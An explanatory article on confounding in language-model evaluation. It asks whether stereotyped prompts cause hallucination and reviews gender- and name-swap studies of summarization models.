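# Does Bias in a Prompt Cause Hallucination? Controlling for Confounders in Language-Model Evaluation

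## How a shared cause can link bias and hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. They sometimes produce unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. They also pick up social stereotypes from their training text. Several studies have found the two problems together, which raises the question of whether a stereotype in a prompt, the text that a user gives the model, makes a hallucination more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* that research on prompt features that accompany hallucination has mostly measured correlations and left the causes unexplored.

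Bias in a prompt can be correlated with hallucination without causing it, because both can depend on the prompt's subject. Stereotypes are more common in texts on some subjects than on others, and models also make more mistakes on some subjects. If these are the same subjects, hallucinations will be more common on stereotyped prompts even if the stereotypes have no influence. Rewording prompts or training the model to resist stereotypes can reduce these errors only if the stereotypes cause them.

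### Senses of bias and kinds of hallucination

*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which presents Spanish and Catalan tests for stereotyped answers, notes that researchers often define "social bias" imprecisely or inconsistently. Following social psychology, it defines a stereotype as a shared belief about what a person is like, based on the group they belong to. The word "bias" can refer to the text, the model or the measurement, and an argument about causes soon goes wrong if it confuses them.

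Zhang and colleagues classify a text's *bias state* as pro-stereotype if the text agrees with a social stereotype, anti-stereotype if it contradicts one, and non-stereotype if it does not involve one. For example, given the stereotype that boys are better at mathematics than girls, a story in which a boy solves a problem that a girl cannot is pro-stereotype. The story becomes anti-stereotype if the two children swap roles, and non-stereotype if both are girls. Because the bias state is a property of the text, a reader can determine it before any model processes the text.

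*Model bias* is a model's tendency to answer in line with a stereotype. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as systematic deviation in a model's responses that reflects disparities, stereotypes or inaccuracies in the training data. In one of its examples, a system translating "the engineer solved the problem" into German may default to the masculine "der Ingenieur", which is 75 times as frequent as the feminine form in an existing English-German corpus. The English sentence doesn't specify the engineer's gender, so the stereotype appears only in the output.

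*Statistical bias* concerns measurement and need not involve social groups. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in a 2022 publication on bias in AI as an effect that systematically distorts a result, unlike random error, which balances out on average. Confounding, described below, produces a statistically biased estimate of how much a text's bias state matters.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucination into two kinds: factuality hallucination, in which the output conflicts with facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucination, in which it contradicts or goes beyond the text or instruction that the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary claims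 that the regulator rejected it. Either kind can occur without the other. A summary that repeats a mistake in its source is false but still faithful, and silently correcting the mistake would make the summary true but unfaithful. Older classifications, such as the division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, only partly overlap with this one, so different studies do not always count the same errors.

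### The causal graph

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even when neither affects the other. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, gives the standard example: ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both. Common sense is enough to see that banning ice cream would not reduce crime. It is less help with prompts and hallucinations, because it is quite plausible that a stereotype could mislead a model.

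A causal graph shows the possible relationships, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here *B* is the bias state of the prompt, *H* is hallucination (1 if the answer contains one, 0 if not) and *Z* is the topic. An arrow runs from *Z* to *B* because some topics attract stereotypes more than others, and another runs from *Z* to *H* because some topics are harder for the model. The disputed arrow would run from *B* to *H*. Zhang and colleagues draw the same graph but use *Z* for confounders in general.

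Even if the disputed arrow from *B* to *H* is missing, the two are still connected by a path that runs backwards from *B* to *Z* and then forwards to *H*. Statisticians call this a backdoor path. A stereotyped prompt is more likely to be about, say, crime, and a prompt about crime is more likely to produce a hallucination, so bias and hallucination can occur together even when the stereotype has no effect on the answer.

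Good evidence supports the arrow from topic to hallucination. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invented academic references at rates of 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. It attributes the lower rates to denser coverage of the literature in training data. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found that hallucination rates in conversations with real users ranged from 60% on mathematics and number problems to zero on philosophy, definitions and legal concepts. The arrow from topic to bias state depends on the collection of texts, though news articles about men and about women do differ in the topics they cover.

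The conditional probability *P*(*H* = 1 | *B* = *b*) is the share of hallucinations among prompts that happen to have bias state *b*. An evaluator finds it by sorting existing prompts and counting the hallucinations. *P*(*H* = 1 | do(*B* = *b*)) is the share that would result if someone gave every prompt the bias state *b* and left the mix of topics unchanged. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that a person sets the property instead of observing it as it occurs. Intervening on *B* deletes the arrow from *Z* to *B* in the graph, because the topic no longer influences whether the prompt contains a stereotype. This removes the backdoor path, so any remaining difference in hallucination rate between do(*B* = pro-stereotype) and do(*B* = anti-stereotype) must come through *B* itself.

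### A worked example

Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of prompts about crime and 5% of prompts about sport, whether or not they are stereotyped, so the stereotype has no effect. An evaluator collects 100 stereotyped prompts and 100 others. Crime is the topic of 80 of the stereotyped prompts but only 20 of the others.

| Group | Crime prompts | Errors at 20% | Sport prompts | Errors at 5% | Errors per 100 |
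|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 80 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 17 |
| Other | 20 | 4 | 80 | 4 | 8 |

The gap of 9 percentage points between the hallucination rates of 17% and 8% comes entirely from topic, though the evaluator may well conclude from these rates that stereotypes more than double the risk. Testing 10,000 prompts in each group instead of 100 would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't shrink it, so the gap is statistical bias rather than random error.

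The remedy in this case is to compare like with like. Within crime, both groups have a rate of 20%; within sport, both have 5%. To get a single figure for each group, the evaluator averages the topic-specific rates using the same topic weights for both. Pearl and colleagues call the general rule the adjustment formula:

*P*(*H* = 1 | do(*B* = *b*)) = Σ_z *P*(*H* = 1 | *B* = *b*, *Z* = *z*) × *P*(*Z* = *z*)

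Crime and sport each make up 100 of the 200 prompts, so each gets a weight of one half. The adjusted rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% for both the stereotyped prompts and the others, so the adjusted difference is zero, as it should be.

When the stereotype has no effect, the gap between the groups equals the difference in their topic shares multiplied by the difference in error rates between topics: (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. If either factor is zero, so is the gap. Had crime made up 80 of the 100 prompts in each group, both groups would have had an error rate of 17%; with 50 in each, both rates would have been 12.5%. A hard topic that is equally common in both groups raises their error rates but creates no difference between them. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* includes uneven distribution among its conditions for a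 confounder, so age confounds a comparison only if the exposed and the unexposed differ in age. Similarly, the objection that "the prompts were about crime" has force only if one group contained more crime prompts than the other.

Confounding can also inflate a real effect. Suppose stereotypes add 3 percentage points to the failure rate on each topic, so that stereotyped prompts fail 23% of the time on crime and 8% on sport. The raw failure rates are now 20% for stereotyped prompts and 8% for the rest. Adjusting for topic changes them to 15.5% and 12.5%, which recovers the 3-point effect, a quarter of the raw gap. Confounding can even reverse a result. Pearl and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug trial in which 78% of those who took the drug recovered, against 83% of those who did not. Yet the drug did better among both men and women. The overall result was reversed because women recovered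 less often and had taken the drug more often. After adjustment for sex, the recovery rates are 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

Some measures of model bias don't separate the effect of a prompt's topic from the effect of the group it mentions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives one possible definition of fairness, under which a model is fair to two groups if its answers to prompts about each receive the same average score. A model that treats every prompt on a given topic alike could still fail that test if the prompts about one group were mostly about crime.

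The same problem arises in real data, where the true cause of a gap is unknown. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about 21,727 US political news articles, using only the article as evidence. Llama 3 8B hallucinated in 15.0% of its sentences on articles from left-leaning sources and 13.4% on articles from right-leaning ones. Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B showed gaps in the same direction. Hallucinations also clustered in contested subjects such as presidential elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control, and Wang and colleagues list topic distribution among the possible explanations for the gap. If error rates on hard and easy topics differed by 15 points, as in the example above, the share of hard topics would have to differ by only about 11 points between left and right sources to produce a 1.6-point gap. However,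 GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions on the same articles and had practically identical rates, 7.9% and 7.8%. If topic explains the other models' gaps, it must matter less for GPT-4o-mini. That is possible, since GPT-4o-mini makes fewer errors overall, but only a comparison within topics could confirm it.

Sentiment can confound the comparison in the same way as topic. Stereotyped prompts may be more negative in tone than others, and negative wording may itself reduce accuracy. *Prompt Sentiment* (2025) reports factual accuracy of 92.3% for neutral prompts, 89.7% for positive ones and 84.5% for negative ones. If we treat the shortfalls from 100% as error rates, the rate is 7.7% for neutral prompts and 15.5% for negative ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 stereotyped prompts are negative, compared with 20 of 100 others, and that the rest are neutral. The error rate would then be 13.9% for the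 stereotyped prompts and 9.3% for the others, even if the stereotypes themselves had no effect.

The size of this distortion in practice is uncertain. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added emotional sentences to prompts and found that accuracy changed by less than 2% in every category. With changes that small, the same imbalance would produce a false gap of little more than one point. Sentiment may also be correlated with other features of a text. In *RATE*, a paper on the models that developers use to score answers, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) imagine a dataset in which the very negative texts also have more typos and sloppier formatting. An evaluator who compared negative with positive texts in that dataset would measure the effects of typos and formatting along with the effect of tone.

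### Adjusting afterwards or editing the text

The calculation with crime and sport is an example of stratification, in which the analyst divides the data into groups that share a value of the confounder, compares within each group and averages the results. Stratification works on existing texts, and a reader can check every step, but it can handle only so many groups. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* (2025) gives the example of a medical study that has to account for two sexes, six bands of body mass and three smoking habits. These make 36 strata, and the risk of a chance finding grows as the strata get smaller. Analysts with many confounders usually turn to regression, which estimates the influence of all of them at once but requires assumptions about how they combine.

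No such method can adjust for something that nobody recorded. Pearl and colleagues describe the tobacco industry's argument that a gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. As long as the gene remained unobserved, researchers could not determine from data on smoking and cancer alone how much of the link was causal, however many patients the data covered. They could still work out how strong the gene's influence would have to be to explain the whole link, which is often informative. Measuring a set of variables that blocks every backdoor path is enough, even if the set omits some causes of *B*, provided that *B* influences none of the variables in it. But analysts have to know the graph well enough to choose the set.

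Evaluators of language models regularly face this kind of confounding. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a system that sends each query to a small or a large model. If it sends the harder queries to the large model, the logs can make that model look worse. Adjusting for difficulty requires the logs to contain whatever made a query hard. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the recorded context are enough, and topic labels alone contain much less information.

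The alternative to adjustment is to intervene on the text. The evaluator takes one prompt and writes a second version with a different bias state, keeping the topic, the events and the tone. These features then cannot differ between the groups, and neither can any other feature that the edit leaves alone. The main advantage over adjustment is that this includes features nobody thought to measure. The method suits language models unusually well because an evaluator can give a model both versions of a prompt and compare the answers directly. Medical researchers have to compare different people, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it.

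Pearl and colleagues point out that reasoning with the do notation tacitly assumes that an intervention has no side effects. An edit to a prompt must therefore reliably set the prompt's bias, change nothing else, and alter each version to the same degree. Changing "he" to "she" comes close to meeting these conditions. Rewriting a whole paragraph may also change its length, fluency or vocabulary, and the comparison then measures the combined effect of all these changes.

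When an experiment changes two things at once, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Earlier research trained chatbots on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone and found them less reliable afterwards. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) noted that this training changed both the tone and the material the model had most recently been trained on. They therefore trained a comparison model on the same 15,870 conversations with the original wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. On school mathematics, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original wording but rose slightly with the warm version. Most of the decline therefore came from the training material, but tone had some effect. On TriviaQA, a test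 of factual recall, the same model lost 6 points with the warm version and 2 with the original.

Evaluators can combine the two remedies. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a user message that displays a thinking error, such as an unrealistic plan, influences the model's reasoning. It kept the scenario fixed and changed only the message. Since a biased message and a neutral one may also differ in style, it then matched messages on sentiment, assertiveness, emotional intensity and word count. The comparison designed to detect an effect of style found an effect near zero in all eight models. The paper treats this as ruling out style. That conclusion is somewhat strong because it rests on a lack of statistical significance, but the matching does cover the most obvious side effects of changing the message.

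### Controlling for too much

An evaluator who responds to these dangers by holding constant everything that can be measured can introduce new errors. Suppose stereotyped prompts lead the model to write longer answers, and longer answers contain more hallucinations because they include more claims. Length is then a mediator, a variable on the path from *B* to *H*.

Suppose the numbers from the worked example now describe answer length instead of topic. Of 100 stereotyped prompts, 80 produce long answers, compared with 20 of 100 other prompts, and 20% of long answers and 5% of short ones contain a hallucination. As before, the hallucination rates are 17% and 8%, and adjusting for length makes both 12.5%. Here the adjustment is a mistake, because stereotypes do cause 9 additional hallucinations per 100 prompts by making answers longer, and adjusting for length removes that effect. The two tables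 are identical, but the causal direction differs, since topic influences the bias state, whereas the bias state influences length. The evaluator can't distinguish the two cases by running a statistical test on the table and has to know how the data arose. In this case the order of events helps, since the prompt exists before the answer does.

Adjusting for a mediator does not always shrink an effect. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated a study of education and breast cancer in which more education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall. After adjustment for smoking, the estimate rose to 13 points. More educated women smoked less, which lowered their risk, while other consequences of education raised it. Holding smoking constant removed the protective effect and left the harmful ones. Similarly, if a familiar stereotype made a scene easier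 for the model to process but also lengthened its answers, adjusting for length could make a harmful overall effect appear helpful.

An evaluator may reasonably want to know whether stereotypes affect hallucination other than through length. Estimating this direct effect requires further assumptions, chiefly that nothing unmeasured influences both length and hallucination. The total effect of the bias state has to be estimated without adjusting for length.

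Models refuse some prompts, and dropping these before computing the hallucination rate causes a different kind of problem. Smit and colleagues count restricting the data in this way as a form of adjustment. Both the bias state and the prompt's difficulty can affect whether the model answers, which makes answering a common effect of the two, or a collider. As *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) explains, selecting on a common effect can link variables that were independent before.

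Suppose that half the prompts in each group are hard, with an error rate of 20%, and half are easy, with an error rate of 5%. The bias state doesn't affect the quality of an answer, so a model that answered every prompt would have an error rate of 12.5% in both groups. Suppose, however, that the model declines 40 of the 50 hard stereotyped prompts and answers all the others. Of the 60 stereotyped prompts it answers, 10 are hard and 50 are easy, so it is expected to hallucinate on 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 of them, a rate of 7.5%. The rate in the other group is still 12.5%. Stereotypes now appear to make the model's answers more accurate, but the rates differ only because the model declined most of the hard stereotyped prompts. Adjustment cannot correct for this if nobody recorded the difficulty of the prompts.

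The choice of what to count can also change how models rank. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages mentioned, 5.02%, and the lowest as a share of all responses, 2.15%. It had declined 31.51% of the prompts, and a refusal counts as a response but mentions no package. Both figures are correct. The first measures how far a user can trust a package name the model supplies, and the second measures how often a request ends in a false one. An evaluator comparing bias states can keep every prompt and record refusals as a separate outcome. In the example with hard and easy prompts, the stereotyped group then shows 40 refusals, 4.5 hallucinations and 55.5 correct answers per 100 prompts, against 0, 12.5 and 87.5 for the others. Stereotyped prompts yield fewer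 hallucinations in this example because the model refuses many of them.

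## News articles about men and women differ in topic

News articles that mention many women tend to cover different subjects from those that mention many men, so comparing a model's output on the two groups also compares its output on different subjects. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) measured this difference and then removed it by editing the articles. They tested seven models from 2019 to 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design.

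Steen and Markert counted gendered words such as "he", "daughter" and "women" in two standard collections of news articles, CNN/DM (from CNN and the Daily Mail) and XSum (from the BBC). Male words made up 62% of these in CNN/DM and 74% in XSum. The researchers then sorted the articles by topic, based on whether words like "league" and "season" or words like "family" and "children" were more frequent. In sport articles, 14% of the gendered words were female in each collection. In family articles, 49% were female in CNN/DM and 36% in XSum.

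The pattern persists in current news and extends beyond sport. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) covers 30,049 news items that volunteers in 94 countries coded on one day in May 2025. In newspapers, radio and television, women were 15% of the people in sports stories, 22% in politics, 36% in science and health, and 43% in celebrity and arts news.

### Four artificial summarizers

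A program that shortens such articles will mention more men than women even if it ignores gender. To find out whether a common measure can distinguish this from bias in the program itself, Steen and Markert wrote four simple summarizers whose behaviour they knew exactly. Each copies whole sentences from the article:

- **Random** picks three sentences at random.
- **Lead** takes the first three sentences.
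- **Topic** picks sentences at random, but takes six from a sport article, one from a family article and three from any other.
- **Sexist** takes the three sentences with the most male words from a sport article and the three with the most female words from a family article. On other articles it picks at random.

Only Sexist uses gender. The bias score is the difference between the female share of gendered words in the summaries and the female share in a reference. An earlier benchmark used a 50:50 split as the reference, while Steen and Markert's adjusted score uses the split in the input articles.

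| Summarizer | Against 50:50, CNN/DM | Against 50:50, XSum | Against input, CNN/DM | Against input, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Lead | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Measured against a 50:50 split, the deliberately sexist program looks the least biased of the four. Choosing the most female sentences from family articles adds many women to the summaries, while choosing the most male sentences from sport articles removes few because those articles contain so few to begin with, so the two distortions don't cancel out. The CNN/DM scores imply that the female share rises from 38% in the articles to about 48% in the summaries, which happens to be close to half. Random and Lead score worse only because they reproduce the mix in the articles.

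Adjusting for the input brings the scores of Random and Lead down to almost zero, as it should. But Topic, which doesn't use gender, now scores worse than Sexist in both collections. It copies six times as many sentences from a sport article as from a family article, and sport articles are mostly about men.

A small example shows why the adjustment fails. Suppose a collection has 100 sport articles and 100 family articles of equal length, every sentence contains one gendered word, and the female shares are 14% and 49%. The female share of the whole input is then 31.5%. Topic copies 600 sentences about sport, with 84 female words, and 100 about family, with 49, so its female share is 19% and its score is 0.125. Sexist writes 300 sentences about each topic, but lowers the female share to 4% in sport and raises it to 79% in family. Its 600 sentences contain 12 + 237 = 249 female words, or 41.5%,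 for a score of 0.10, so Sexist again looks better than Topic. If the evaluator instead compared summaries with articles separately for each topic, Topic would score zero on both, and Sexist would score 0.10 on sport and 0.30 on family.

The adjustment corrects for the overall numbers of men and women but not for topic. Comparing within topics works in this example because the program responds to exactly the two topics that the evaluator has labelled. With a real model, nobody knows in advance which differences between articles affect its output.

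### Changing the gender of people in real articles

For this reason, Steen and Markert edited real articles by rule instead of selecting a balanced subset of existing ones, which would have required them to know beforehand what to balance. They also rejected articles written by a language model, since such models have their own biases.

The articles came from the newswire part of OntoNotes, which contains reports from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Annotators had marked people's names and linked them to later mentions of the same person. These annotations matter because software that matches pronouns to names can itself be biased. A program replaced each person's first name, pronouns and any title such as "Mr.", drawing the new first names from the 1990 US census and keeping the surnames. Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 articles, or 13,660 texts,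 with half the people in each article male and half female. They also made a second set of the same size in which everyone in a given version had the same gender.

The program now sets the gender of the people in the text, so gender no longer depends on topic. An article about a football club is as likely to feature women as an article about childcare.

Steen and Markert then tested whether men in an article were more likely than women to appear in its summary. Their inclusion score divides the higher odds of a mention by the lower and subtracts one, so it is zero when the odds are equal. They also examined people who appeared in the summary but not in the article, a form of faithfulness hallucination. The score for this is the distance between the gender mix of the invented people and 50:50, with a maximum of 0.5. To determine an invented person's gender, they counted the pronouns in the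 matching Wikipedia article or, if there was none, looked up the first name in the census.

BART and Pegasus are summarization models, each with one version trained on CNN/DM and one on XSum. The Llama-2 models are chatbots in three sizes. The last column is calculated from the two counts before it, which omit names of unknown gender.

| Model | Inclusion score | Invented, as share of people named | Invented men | Invented women | Men's share |
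|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (CNN/DM) | 0.02 | 4.65% | 238 | 29 | 89% |
| BART (XSum) | 0.02 | 51.28% | 1,465 | 212 | 87% |
| Pegasus (CNN/DM) | 0.03 | 3.29% | 170 | 24 | 88% |
| Pegasus (XSum) | 0.01 | 33.69% | 662 | 153 | 81% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.00 | 2.97% | 290 | 32 | 90% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.04 | 2.95% | 545 | 35 | 94% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.02 | 1.24% | 259 | 26 | 91% |

Gender had almost no influence on who was mentioned. Even the highest inclusion score, 0.04, means the odds of a mention were 4% higher for one gender. But among the invented people, men outnumbered women by at least four to one in every model.

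A score near zero could also mean that the measure is insensitive. To test this, Steen and Markert told Llama-2 13B to focus on the women in the text, and its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. They also checked 140 summaries by hand and found that, of the 18 people their method had classed as invented and assigned a gender, two were in the article. The program had left words such as "chairman" unchanged, but correcting them in 100 articles made no significant difference to the scores.

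The check on naturalness is less convincing. GPT-3.5 rated the relevance of summaries of the original and edited articles from one to five. Steen and Markert regard the differences as minor because all are smaller than one standard deviation, but the standard deviation measures the spread of individual ratings, and an average over hundreds of summaries is much more precise. Llama-2 7B's average rating fell from 3.85 to 3.50, a drop of roughly four standard errors. Its summaries of the edited articles also named fewer people, 0.97 on average compared with 1.22 for the originals. The editing evidently affected this model, though ratings for the other six changed by 0.13 points or less.

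### Where the invented men come from

The skew among invented people may come from names the models memorized in training rather than from a bias toward men. The names that the Llama-2 models invented most often include Mikhail Gorbachev, Erich Honecker and Richard Nixon, and most of the others are also politicians from the period of the articles. In many cases the model had restored the name that the edit replaced. If an article about Gorbachev gives him a woman's first name and keeps his surname, a model may still write "Mikhail Gorbachev", and the measure counts him as an invented man. Steen and Markert checked the Llama-2 summaries by hand and concluded that conflicts between the edited names and the models' training data explain most of the inventions.

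To test the explanation, they replaced the surnames as well. The skew remained in all seven models, although in Llama-2 13B the score fell from 0.44 to 0.32 as men's share fell from 94% to 82%. This doesn't rule out memory, because an article about the leader of the Soviet Union still describes the same events when he has a different surname, and those events may be enough for a model to reproduce his name. The score also wouldn't show a fall in the number of inventions if men's share stayed the same.

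In their experiment on race, Steen and Markert replaced both first names and surnames in a slightly smaller set of the same articles. Llama-2 70B then invented 0.46% of the people it named, compared with 1.24% when the surnames were kept, and Llama-2 13B invented 1.28% instead of 2.95%. This is what one would expect if surnames were prompting the models to recall real people. But the rate rose for three of the four BART and Pegasus models, in one case by about a third.

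BART and Pegasus also invented men in another way. The versions trained on CNN/DM often attributed an article to a CNN contributor who had nothing to do with it. Three of these contributors, Bob Greene, David Frum and Peter Bergen, account for 163 of the 238 men that BART invented, and a fourth, Frida Ghitis, for 15 of the 29 women. The ratio of 238 to 29 therefore depends largely on who wrote for CNN when the training data were collected. The XSum version of BART named the journalist Farai Sevenzo 352 times, usually in a stock phrase about letters from African journalists. These are real errors, and more troubling than restoring a politician's name, because they credit well-known people with articles they did not write. But they reflect a few memorized phrases more than any general difference in how the models treat men and women.

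Research suggests that when a text contradicts a model's memory, the way the text was edited affects which one the model follows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) substituted names in a passage, models answered from memory in 47% of cases. When Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent passages supporting a new answer, the models followed the text in 96% of cases. An article with swapped names resembles the passages of Longpre and colleagues because the rest of it still fits the original person.

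Newer models may make this mistake less often. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, but their wrong answers rarely matched the original ones. The models were answering questions rather than summarizing, and the edits removed many more clues than changing a first name does. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliar names can cause errors even when the model doesn't use the familiar ones instead.

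The size of the skew also depends on the gender ratio used as the reference. Steen and Markert chose 50:50 because an invented person has no counterpart in the article, which is reasonable, especially as half the people in the edited articles were women. But if the models were drawing on the news of the time, the gender mix of that news is relevant too. According to Macharia and colleagues, women were 17% of the people in newspaper, radio and television news in 1995. Against that figure, the scores would fall from 0.31–0.44 to 0.02–0.11. Women were only 7% of the people in political stories and 10% in economic stories, which is about the share of women among the people that the Llama-2 models invented.

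The right reference depends on the question. The 50:50 score describes what readers see, which is mostly invented men. A comparison with old news tests whether the models add to the imbalance in their training material, and there is little sign that they do. Topic also matters in this comparison, because swapping names breaks the link between an article's topic and the gender of the people in it, but not the link between the topic and the people the model associates with it.

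### The gender of invented people and their number

Steen and Markert observe that the models' most problematic behaviour stems from hallucination, which fits other researchers' finding that models invent nationalities in summaries of biographies. They conclude that hallucination and bias are connected and suggest making models more faithful as a remedy. Fewer inventions would mean fewer invented men, but that does not show that bias causes the inventions. The hallucination score is based on *P*(male | invented), the share of men among the people a model invents. Testing whether the gender of the people in an article affects hallucination requires *P*(invented | do(gender)), the rate of invention when the evaluator sets their gender. The two can vary independently. The XSum version of BART invented more than half the people it named and the CNN/DM version fewer than one in twenty, yet men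 made up 87% and 89% of the invented people, respectively.

The all-male and all-female versions of the articles would allow the required comparison of invention rates, but Steen and Markert give only a combined rate for each model. Even separate rates would need careful interpretation. If most people in the original articles were men, the all-female versions differ more from what the models learned in training, and this alone could produce more errors.

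They did find one effect of gender on the content of hallucinations. When people in the articles took up positions of power, the XSum version of BART sometimes added that they were the first of their gender to do so. Its summaries contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times and "first man" or "first male" once. Because the versions of each article differ only in gender, the person's gender must have prompted the addition. But this is one phrase in one model, and the summaries of the all-male versions may have contained other unsupported claims instead.

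In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on eight newer models, using one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles. Claude 4 had the highest hallucination score, 0.500, while the others ranged from 0.259 to 0.450. Mekky and colleagues describe the score as a rate of invented names and conclude that Claude 4 struggles with hallucination. They misread the score, which is 0.500 whenever all the invented people whose gender could be determined had the same gender, even if there was only one such person. With two, each equally likely to be a man or a woman, the average score would still be 0.25. A model that hardly ever invents people can therefore easily get a worse score than one that does so constantly. Mekky and colleagues do not give the number of invented people, so the scores cannot show whether newer models have the same skew.

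In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), Cunningham, Cross and Greene had five models, including GPT-5, summarize 50 European Parliament debates. The models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted less of what those speakers said. The analysis adjusts for when each person spoke, since several models neglected the middle of a debate. However, because these were real debates, speakers from different parties also made different arguments, so the gap may partly reflect content that was easier to summarize.

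*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether gender changes the number of hallucinations. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people in London, used Llama 3 to produce a version of each with the gender reversed, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then wrote 29,616 summaries of the two versions at six length settings. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's. In one case it listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but gave the woman only "subsequent health complications".

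A difference like this could arise because the model left out a woman's diagnoses or because it invented a man's. Rickman therefore searched all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the corresponding record. The search found 18 cases, 11 in summaries about women and 7 in summaries about men. If gender had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. With so few cases, even a fairly large relative difference could go undetected, but invented diagnoses were too rare to explain the differences in Gemma's summaries. The search covered only these terms, so it would not have detected an invented event or a real diagnosis described wrongly.

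## Swapped names in biographies, and the part played by fame

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) replaced the names in Wikipedia biographies with names from other countries and counted how many of the resulting summaries gave the wrong nationality. Their experiment measures how changing a name affects the rate of hallucination, whereas Steen and Markert's gender swaps mainly showed the gender of the people a model invents.

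### A foreign name in an unchanged biography

The biographies are the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages about more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities, and each gives the person's name and nationality. One describes Antoine Richard, a former sprinter from France who won the French 100 metres title five times. Ladhak and colleagues changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara and left the rest of the text unchanged. BART then wrote that the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

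Ladhak and colleagues counted what they call a name-nationality hallucination whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one in the biography. They sampled 400 swapped biographies for each pair of countries and tested the versions of BART and Pegasus trained on XSum, the collection of BBC articles.

| Origin of inserted name | BART | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|
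| The Americas | 2.83% | 0.62% |
| Europe | 13.08% | 1.37% |
| Asia | 27.10% | 4.57% |
| Africa | 3.66% | 1.60% |

Pegasus makes fewer of these errors, probably in part because it copies more from the biography, and a nationality copied from there is correct. The passages it copies average 8.5 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2 for BART.

Since only the name changed, differences in subject or wording between the biographies cannot explain the errors. In biographies of Americans, BART made the error in 41% of cases with a Japanese name and 3% with a German one. However, a swap pairs the name with an unlikely life story, and a Japanese name is probably more surprising in an American biography than a German one. Implausible content may cause errors by itself. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that small and medium-sized models hallucinated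 about twice as often when describing fictional or counterfactual data as when describing true data, though large models were generally stable.

The country-by-country results suggest that the error rate depends heavily on which names are put in which biographies. BART gave the wrong nationality in 0.3% of Brazilian biographies with a French name and in 51% of Japanese biographies with a French name. Overall, European names caused errors in 21% of Asian and African biographies but only 6% of American and European ones. A control edit of the same size, such as swapping one French name for another, would help show how much of the effect comes from the mismatch between name and nationality.

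BART and Pegasus might also have memorized facts about the real Naoki Tsukahara, since the training data of such models usually includes Wikipedia. To test this, Ladhak and colleagues inserted names from outside Wikipedia into the same biographies. BART's error rates were 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese. They conclude that memorization of individuals does not explain the pattern, because Asian names still cause more errors.

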